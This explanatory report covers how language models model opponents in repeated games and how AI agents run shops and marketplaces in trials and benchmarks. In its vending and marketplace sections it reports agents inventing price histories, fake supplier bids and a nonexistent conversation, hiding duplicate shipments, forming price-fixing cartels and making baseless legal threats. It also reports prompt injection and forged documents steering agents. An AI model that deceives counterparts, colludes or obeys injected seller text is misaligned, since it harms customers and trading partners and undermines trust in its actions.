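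A language model takes the rules and the record of play as text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it can be prompted to forecast an opponent's next move. These probabilities are practically never zero, so a single move can't show that the opponent is outside the model class. The model can still fail to capture a pattern across many moves. If it gives the opponent's actual move a probability of 70% in every round, its probability for the first 100 moves together is about 3 × 10^−16. A workable test is whether the forecasts improve as the record gets longer. The result also depends on the prompt, since GPT-5.4 could forecast its hide-and-seek opponents almost perfectly once Xie and colleagues supplied the opponents' rules.

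A model's moves alone are weak evidence of what it predicts its opponent will do. It may defect to protect itself against an opponent it predicts will defect, or to exploit one it predicts will cooperate. Researchers can also ask the model to forecast its opponent's moves, but asking may change how it plays.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and a colleague (2026) got around part of this problem by interrupting the model's written reasoning after every sentence. At each point they asked the model which type of opponent it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probability of each answer. They also found signs in the model's internal activity of ideas that the written reasoning left out, such as a fear of exploitation. But the question about the opponent is multiple choice, so it can measure belief only in types the researchers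 thought of.

### GPT-4 and the opponent who defected once

The best-known experiments use models from 2023, which are now very old. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models. They described each game in plain sentences, labelled the choices with neutral letters, and told the models that it would last ten rounds. After each round, they added the result to the prompt. The models played 1,224 games against each other, and GPT-4 did best, earning 85% of the points possible for it under ideal conditions.

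In Akata and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. One test opponent defected in round one and then cooperated in the other nine rounds, whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 cooperated in round one and then defected in the other nine. It did much the same when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the choices or the cover story, with a partial exception when the payoffs were in coins.

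Against an opponent who always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in every round and earned 80 points, although defecting would have earned it 100. It was therefore not simply maximizing its score. When an opponent defected even once, GPT-4 switched from always cooperating to always defecting.

### Whether permanent retaliation is an overreaction

Suppose the opponent defects in round one while the agent cooperates, so the agent scores zero. From round two, the opponent might copy the agent's previous move or always cooperate.

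Against the copier, an agent that retaliates forever gets 10 in round two, because the copier is still repeating the agent's cooperation from round one. Both then defect for eight rounds, which earns the agent another 40, for a total of 50. An agent that forgives gets 8 in each of the nine rounds, or 72. Against the unconditional cooperator, retaliation earns 9 × 10 = 90 and forgiveness still earns 72.

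If p is the probability that the opponent is a copier, retaliation earns 90 − 40p on average, which is less than 72 when p is above 45%. An agent that considers only unconditional cooperators should retaliate, and one that expects mostly copiers should forgive.

A third plan is to defect in rounds two and three and see what the opponent does in round three. If the opponent cooperates, the agent keeps defecting. If the opponent defects, it must be a copier, so the agent goes back to cooperating.

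| Plan from round two | Against the copier | Against the unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Defect for ever | 50 | 90 |
| Cooperate throughout | 72 | 72 |
| Defect twice, then decide | 63 | 90 |

With these two possible opponents, defecting forever is never better than defecting twice and then deciding. Retaliating in round two can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake to keep retaliating after round three whatever the opponent does. This changes if the opponent might never forgive a defection, because returning to cooperation then only loses points.

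The opponent was the unconditional cooperator, so GPT-4 got 90 points, the most it could earn after cooperating in round one. By round four it had seen the opponent cooperate after a defection, which is good evidence that defecting was safe. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 overreacted. An opponent that defects once and then copies GPT-4's moves would be a better test.

In the 2023 preprint, Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. An agent should do this if it now believes the first defection may have been a mistake, but GPT-4 may simply have responded to the added sentence as a hint to cooperate.

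### An opponent that takes turns

Akata and colleagues found a clearer failure in a game where two players score only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. A player gets 10 points if both pick that player's favourite and 7 if both pick the other's. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers wrote an opponent that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite.

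GPT-4 chose its own favourite option in all ten rounds. It matched the opponent's choice in five of them and earned 50 points. Matching in every round would have earned it 85. This miscoordination lowered both players' scores.

The alternating opponent was within GPT-4's model class. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round five, and when shown the same game as an outside observer, it did so from round three. But it didn't use its predictions to choose its own moves.

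Akata and colleagues fixed most of the problem by asking GPT-4 to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 began alternating in round five and matched the opponent in eight of ten rounds, which is worth 71 points.

In an experiment with 195 people, those who played this game with the prompted version of GPT-4 scored about 0.74 points more per round than those who played with the ordinary version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides cooperated slightly more often with the prompted version, but the participants' scores didn't measurably change.

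### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, using prompts with the same structure. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, depending on the opponent's previous move.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
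| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The last column does not measure GPT-4's refusal to forgive, because tit-for-tat would score 0% there even though it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again. The column also includes opponents who always defect, and cooperating with them would be a mistake.

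The middle column is more informative. One of the opponents chose at random, and a model that never forgave would hardly ever cooperate with that opponent after the first few rounds. Claude Opus 4.6's 92.8% therefore suggests that it usually goes back to cooperating, unlike GPT-4. The Gemini models are harder to judge. Affonso calls them grudge-holders because of their figures in the last column, but those are only a few percentage points below Claude's. The most capable models also played each opponent only once per game, so their individual figures are imprecise.

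GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano defect almost regardless of what the opponent does, so their defection isn't an overreaction to the opponent's moves. LLaMA 3.3 cooperates more often after the opponent defects than after the opponent cooperates, which an opponent could exploit by defecting.

A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the old one. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. A program that had learned to play against one of them could therefore face an unfamiliar opponent after that model's routine upgrade.

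*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on tournaments in which each round could be the last. After cooperating with an opponent who defected, Gemini cooperated in the next round 3.4% of the time when the chance of the game ending was 10%, and 1.7% when it was 25%. At 75%, it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance rose from 10% to 25%.

With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, forgiving a copier pays if the chance of the game ending after each round is q and

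8/q > 10 + 5(1/q − 1),

which is true when q is below 60%. Defecting at 75% is therefore right even against a copier. At 10% or 25%, refusing to forgive makes sense only if the opponent is probably not a copier.

Li and Shirado (2025) found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than ordinary models. Groups with more reasoning models also earned less over repeated rounds.

### How retaliation hides the evidence

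The experiment by Das and colleagues helps explain why a model might fail to recognise a copier. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma against five types of opponent. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the model could see the last ten.

Fairly early in its reasoning, the model identified opponents who always cooperated or always defected. Tit-for-tat was much harder to identify, and the model ended nearly half of the rounds against it with the wrong type. As mutual defections built up, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent who always defects, and kept defecting.

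This mistake is easy to make because the two opponents behave identically once both sides are defecting. If all ten visible rounds are mutual defections, the record cannot show which opponent the agent faces, because the agent's own retaliation has removed the evidence it needs. Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist had a similar problem, since the price it charged determined which sales figures it saw.

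Missing evidence wasn't the only cause of the wrong answers. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final answer was wrong, it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning. It also expressed less doubt as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

A wrong belief about the opponent doesn't always lead to a poor choice. Against an opponent who chose at random, the model identified the opponent's type correctly only 26% of the time, but it chose the best action with an average probability of 87%, because the best action, defecting, is also the safe choice when the opponent's type is uncertain.

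### Expecting people to be too rational

The standard argument for defecting in a game with a known last round assumes that the opponent reasons the same way. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a rational player defects then. Cooperating in round nine therefore can't earn any goodwill, and the same reasoning works back to round one. But according to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time even in the last round, and about 37% of the time in one-round games.

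*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and other models with a large set of human decisions. The predictions were closer to expected value theory, in which people always pick the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people did. For example, a model that follows this theory would predict that anyone offered a choice between $45 for certain and a 50% chance of $100 will gamble, although many people would take the $45.

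People make a similar mistake about each other. When Liu and colleagues asked models what a person's choices revealed about that person, the answers correlated highly with those of human judges. A model can therefore interpret behaviour much as people do and still predict it poorly.

Players in number-guessing contests can do badly by expecting too much rationality from others. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winning guess is the one closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, they all pick zero. But people guess about 37 on average in the first round, according to Affonso, so a two-thirds target would be about 25. A guess of zero misses that by about 25 points, as does a guess of 50 from someone who hasn't thought about the other players at all. Someone who expects the others to average 50 would guess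 33, and someone who expects them to guess 33 would guess 22, only about 3 away from the target.

A low guess may mean that a model overestimates its opponents, or only that it can do the reasoning. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points to a way to tell these apart. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so the best guess is zero whatever the opponent does. With more players, the best guess depends on what the model expects the others to guess. A model that picks zero in both versions can reason well but may expect too much of people. One that picks zero against a single opponent and 25 against many probably has a realistic view of them.

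These contests don't show a consistent bias. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that models trained to reason can outperform human subjects. Affonso measures how many steps ahead models reason and how close they get to equilibrium, but those models played each other and fixed programs, so the scores don't show what the models expect of people.

The best evidence that models overestimate people's rationality therefore comes from studies of individual choices rather than games, using models from 2024, and the bias may be fairly easy to correct. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce how groups of people behave on average in cooperation games, without instructions to act as particular characters. This suggests that models can represent human irrationality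 but don't always predict it.

### Sampling one hypothesis at a time

Kang (2026) reports a more optimistic result in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, which appeared in March. The agents in the paper, like those of Leike and colleagues, use a form of Thompson sampling. After every round, each agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and plans the best response to it for the rest of the game. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because the models' outputs are partly random.

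Acting on a single hypothesis costs the agent something. If its beliefs put probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on on the hypotheses, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, then by the agent's own estimate it loses at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with the best plan. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, that is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The limit falls to zero as the agent becomes certain.

Kang proves that if all players use this method and carry out the plans they select, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof makes these assumptions about each player's list of hypotheses:

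1. The list is finite.
2. It includes the opponents' true strategies, with a positive starting probability.
3. As play continues, the player's beliefs concentrate on the true strategies or on listed ones that are equivalent to them. Equivalent means that every plan the player could follow from that point would earn the same against either.

The second assumption is a grain of truth. The theorem also leaves out games such as rock-paper-scissors, where players try to outguess each other.

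Kang tested the method on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games that lasted at least 200 rounds. The prompt listed possible strategies for the opponent, and the model picked one. Ordinary software then simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the best.

In the main test, the prompt also described a cooperative strategy that the opponent was likely to follow. Agents using the method cooperated as described in at least 99.5% of late rounds in every game, while the same model with Akata and colleagues' predict-first prompt never did. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, the rates were 73% to 79% with the method and 0% to 15% with the predict-first prompt. On a looser measure that also accepted any equilibrium of a single round, such as mutual defection, agents with the predict-first prompt scored 100% in all five games with known payoffs.

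Both players were always copies of the same model using the same method, so these experiments don't test what happens when the opponent isn't on the list. The results from Das and colleagues also give reason to doubt that models update their beliefs as the theorem requires, since their models often abandoned a correct answer without being shown any new moves.

### When the opponent is not on the list

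The proof doesn't cover an opponent whose strategy isn't on the list. In Kang's experiments, each listed strategy predicts definite moves, and the agent eliminates it after one wrong prediction. An unlisted opponent may eventually contradict every listed strategy, which at least makes the failure visible. If the listed strategies allow for occasional errors, the agent may instead become certain of a wrong strategy, like the learners in Berk's theorem.

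The agent can also misjudge its opponent without ever seeing a surprising move. Suppose its list contains only "always cooperates" and "always defects", and the opponent is the one who defects in round one and then copies the agent's previous move. Defecting is the best response to both entries, so the agent defects. The opponent's first move eliminates "always cooperates". After that, the opponent copies the agent's defections, so every move fits "always defects".

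The agent earns 50 points, although it could have earned 72 by cooperating throughout. Its forecasts are correct in every round after the first. It is certain of its hypothesis, so the loss from acting on it is zero under Kang's formula. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so this would count as a success under the looser measure. To discover its mistake, the agent would have to cooperate once and see how the opponent responds in the next round, but under either hypothesis on its list, cooperating would only lose points.

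## Language-model agents that buy, sell and negotiate

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop at its San Francisco office, and staff soon discovered that they could talk it into selling at a loss. Unlike a model in a laboratory game, which can lose only points and knows every move the other player can make, Claude could lose money and had to deal with customers who could say anything.

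### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI agents. The agent had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices, searched the web, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without the agent knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

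The agent lost money, with the steepest drop coming from tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It also gave discount codes to people who argued for them and gave some items away. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

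The agent also made mistakes unrelated to generosity. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. After a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused that last episode. It blames the business failures on weak tools, poor memory and Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which probably made it too willing to grant requests.

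### A manager and better records

For the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, a database tracked customers and orders, and the agent could collect payment before buying anything. New instructions made the agent check costs and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to set targets and rule on financial requests.

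Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared. After a chief executive agent was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But this agent approved nearly 90% of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which bring in no money. The agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of it. Anthropic thinks the checks before each quote helped more. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the agents may not account for all of the improvement.

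Staff then found other weaknesses. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the shopkeeper accepted this. It then announced that a human employee had been elected as the real chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

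### The newsroom shop

Anthropic's staff were running out of tricks to try, so the company let Wall Street Journal journalists test both versions of the shop. Futurism reports that the newsroom shop started with $1,000 and had one agent as shopkeeper and another as chief executive. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists joined the shop's Slack channel and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero. They first convinced the shopkeeper that it had communist roots, and later presented forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's authority. The shop also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It finished more than $1,000 in debt.

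The journalists were trying to break the shop, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a normal month of trading. But like the people who baited trading bots, they only had to find one request that worked.

### Why the shopkeepers gave things away

The agents may never have considered that a customer might lie to them. If so, they should still charge honest customers a sensible price. Their training may instead have made them eager to please whoever was talking, in which case they should give in to honest requests too, even when they can see the loss. Or they may have lacked the memory and tools to notice the loss, and better records should then help them with honest and dishonest customers alike.

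The best evidence for eagerness to please comes from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines, six models and over 500 users. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" in which everything cost a dollar, including a Tesla Cybertruck. When a customer openly asked for $50,000 of store credit in exchange for $1,000, the agent agreed, even though it had the figures. When someone questioned the finances, it calculated that the happy-hour goods would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue, and asked Andon Labs whether to revise the orders. Andon Labs also finds that reminding an agent of its profit goal helps, which is consistent with the agent having the information but giving it too little weight.

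Eagerness to please doesn't explain why the agent passed up the Irn-Bru offer, because accepting would have pleased the customer and earned about $85. Missing cost information probably explains part of the loss on cubes, since losses became rarer once the agent could always see what it had paid. But Anthropic also changed the model and the instructions during the same phase, so nobody can tell how much the cost display contributed.

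Some customers succeeded through deception. Andon Labs' software used to show agents only a customer's name, so a few people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, though a human had to approve purchases and no order went through. The agent could hardly have told the two accounts apart without a unique account number, so a more suspicious model of customers wouldn't have helped much.

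The forged board notes are harder to classify, because the shopkeeper may not have considered forgery or may have had no way to check for it. Warning an otherwise identical agent that customers forge documents could show which. Claude could recognize some hostile customers, since the first shopkeeper refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions. Its model seems to have included customers who want something harmful, but not customers who would lie to get something for free.

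### Vending-Bench

Real shops produce good anecdotes but few repeated trials. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), nine models each ran a simulated vending machine five times. An agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods from suppliers by email, set prices and used a helper program to stock the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. One person also did the task once, for five hours.

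| Shopkeeper | Average final net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

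These models are now old, but the test is still one of the few that give rates. Every model stopped selling before the end of its average run. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best on average, increased its net worth in only three of five runs.

Most bad runs began when the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. It told its helper to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email, but the goods often came later that day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

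Some agents overreacted instead. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then treated the $2 daily fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping $272.50 for goods that had arrived, and the deadlines in its legal threats shrank from 30 days to one second. It eventually demanded $30,926.50, over 110 times what it had paid. GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection can be defended as sensible play, but Haiku's supplier had done nothing wrong, and Haiku had checked its stock only once. Andon Labs later saw similar behaviour in a real deployment when its staff were slow to handle some refunds. After about half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive was writing to itself about a nuclear payment apocalypse.

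Other agents stopped acting. After writing to the FBI, Sonnet refused every prompt to continue. Gemini 1.5 Pro said it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. Lost sales also have more ordinary causes. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini typed the names of commands instead of using them.

Poor memory explains little of the agents' failures. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) of their history and had to keep notes of anything older. If this limit caused the failures, sales should have stopped around the time the history filled up. They stopped 51 days later for Sonnet and 24 days earlier for Haiku, and the correlation between the two times across the nine models was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a longer memory than with a shorter one.

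Eagerness to please also doesn't explain the legal threats to a supplier. The agents behaved as if either the goods had arrived or something had gone badly wrong, so an error message that ruled out the first was strong evidence for the second. They didn't consider that the delivery might be late. Gemini 2.0 Flash got into the same kind of trouble, but it later noticed the date on the delivery email, worked out what had happened and began selling again. This suggests that a late delivery was within its model class and that it had failed to consider one.

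An agent can also stall when there is no counterpart to misread. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more and seemed to get stuck waiting day after day.

### Current models on Vending-Bench 2

The second version of Andon Labs' benchmark lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Agents again start with $500. The table combines two Andon Labs sources, the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* and results from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

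| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of the $63,000 human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The human figure is Andon Labs' own rough estimate of what a strong strategy could earn in the year.

The early collapses seem to have stopped, at least among the best models. The leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra's average with a margin of ±$1,074. Whether that is a standard deviation or a standard error, it is too small for any of the five or six runs to have ended below $10,000, so none can have stalled in its first weeks. An agent might still overreact and then recover, but its final balance would not show this. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending agents, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents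 succeed or fail.

Andon Labs' recent reports are mostly about agents that mislead their counterparts. In its September tests, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories when dealing with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of a separate business simulation.

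These agents sometimes mislead each other too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 running competing simulated vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A competitor that kept to the agreement would have lost customers.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes agents please whoever addresses them. Newer training may have weakened the habit, or agents may mainly try to please people who talk like a chatbot's users, as the customers on Slack did, and not a wholesaler sending emails.

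### Choosing among sellers

A shopping agent has the opposite job, since it must choose among sellers who want its money. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models represented both sides. In the larger version, 100 customers each wanted one to three items from a business with one or two particular features, such as live music. The 300 businesses were Mexican restaurants in one market and contractors in another. A customer's agent searched a directory and sent messages to the businesses it liked, and their agents replied with offers. The customer's agent could then accept an offer by paying. Each purchase was worth

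V × F − P

to the customer. Here P is the price, V is twice the average price of the wanted items, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

When Bansal and colleagues gave agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. All models did worse with an ordinary search, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 businesses on the list instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

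One reason may be that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. The models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

In an invented example, suitable offers have prices spread evenly between $8 and $16, with an average of $12, and a suitable purchase is worth V = $24 to the buyer. An agent that takes the first offer gains $12 on average. One that waits for three and takes the cheapest pays $10 on average and gains $14. If only half of the offers meet the requirements and the agent doesn't check, taking the first gains 0.5 × 24 − 12 = $0 on average. A long list of search results makes an unsuitable first offer more likely, because the agent may contact more unsuitable businesses. If agents take the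 first offer, sellers would also gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

Bansal and colleagues think that agents accept the first offer because they settle for the first acceptable one. The agents did so even with ordinary sellers, so the sellers' unfamiliarity doesn't explain it. Nor do missing tools, since the agents could have waited for more messages. The better models showed almost no preference for the business at the top of the search results, so they could compare options that arrived together. A tendency to agree to any request would produce much the same behavior, but evidence that the agents also accepted first offers they knew to be bad would favor that explanation.

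In another experiment, a business could put manipulative text in its description. Some versions claimed fake awards or popularity, and others spread scare stories about rivals. The rest used a basic or stronger form of prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent.

| Customer's model | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
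| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from strong prompt injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | The same, and fake awards and invented popularity also worked well |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few completed purchases to judge |

All the models had the same tools, so the differences probably come from the models themselves. Prompt injection can work on an agent that obeys any instruction it reads, even if it represents some sellers as dishonest. But a fake award contains no instruction, so a model that pays more often after reading about one has treated a false claim as true, which fits an agent that doesn't allow for dishonest sellers.

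Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance may not extend to longer dealings. Anthropic described its shopkeeper as still vulnerable in many ways after moving the shop to that model, and customers there could keep trying for months.

### When a stronger agent bargains with a weaker one

An agent can also lose to an honest counterpart that bargains better. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version whose trades people carried out. In two parallel versions, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

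Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the versions and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so having the weaker agent cost sellers about 13% per deal and buyers about 12%. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages are not matched by item, which is probably why the gap is more than twice either estimate.

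The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, Haiku's deals scored 4.06 and Opus's scored 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Haiku's worse deals seem to reflect weaker ordinary bargaining skill. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. None of the explanations for the shopkeepers' losses fits well here. Both models had the same tools, and the market wasn't especially adversarial. If Haiku's main problem were eagerness to please, instructions to bargain hard should have helped, but they had no significant effect across the whole experiment once Anthropic allowed for people's asking prices.

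Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025 about the advantage of larger models. Imas, Lee and Misra, however, found that same year that how people instruct their agents does affect the results.

A strong competitor doesn't always hurt the weakest agents most. In Andon Labs' September tests, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also ran machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus and $7,930 for Grok. Compared with running a machine alone, GPT-6 Sol earned 27% less, Grok 25% less and Opus 12% less. Four games are too few to rank these losses with confidence, but the results don't suggest that GPT-6 Sol won by exploiting the others.

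### Use in late 2026 and the banks' warning

There is little public evidence on how much people buy and sell through such agents, but companies have been preparing for them. Bansal and colleagues mention a payment protocol for agents that Google developed with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. *AutoVend* lists five other benchmarks from 2026 that test how well agents run online or physical shops. The October survey found that agents with broad autonomy are still rare in UK finance.

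Real AI-run shops still look more like experiments than businesses. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report on a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. At about the same time, Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its own platform.

Also in September, six major banks warned that AI agents that shop for consumers could outpace consumer protections and industry standards, expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The banks also see new risks to privacy (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

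Banks have a financial interest in raising this concern because they often bear the cost of card fraud, but the marketplace experiments support it. A seller's text could lead some of the weaker models to send that seller every payment, while the best models mostly ignored it. A shopper's risk therefore depends heavily on which model the agent runs on, and the people in Project Deal couldn't tell when they had the worse model.

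## Ways to detect a wrong opponent model and act safely

An agent may not detect that its model of an opponent is wrong. Designers can prepare for surprises they foresee, for example with trading halts, nested solving, adversarial training or human-regularised learning. For surprises they don't foresee, the agent has to detect that its predictions are failing, or play so that it loses little if they fail.

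### Testing a model against the record

Bayes' rule only ranks an agent's hypotheses, so the agent needs a separate check on whether even the best one is any good. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, test a single model without needing an alternative to compare it with. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. After each round, the agent records the opponent's move and the probability that the model gave to every possible move.
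2. It draws random moves from those probabilities. Repeating this each round builds up about 50 artificial records of what the opponent might have done if the model were right.
3. It scores the real record and the artificial ones for how well they fit the model.
4. It fits a curve to the artificial scores. If the curve's height at the real score is less than 1% of its peak, the agent rejects the model.

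For a normal distribution, this cut-off is about three standard deviations from the mean, so a single check would reject a correct model about one time in 400.

One of their scores divides the probability of the opponent's actual move by that of the most likely move, then averages these ratios over all observed moves. In the earlier example, a hypothesis gave five observed moves probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The most likely moves in those rounds had probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 0.47. If the hypothesis were correct, the score would average 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The observed score is almost three standard deviations below that average, which is a strong reason to doubt the hypothesis even though it ruled out none of the moves.

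Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on opponents whose move probabilities changed at random every round. They ran 500 games with a correct model and 500 with a wrong one, of 10,000 rounds each. With most combinations of scores, the test was correct in nearly 100% of rounds. A score that only compared overall move frequencies was very poor at rejecting wrong models, because these opponents all use every move about equally often in the long run.

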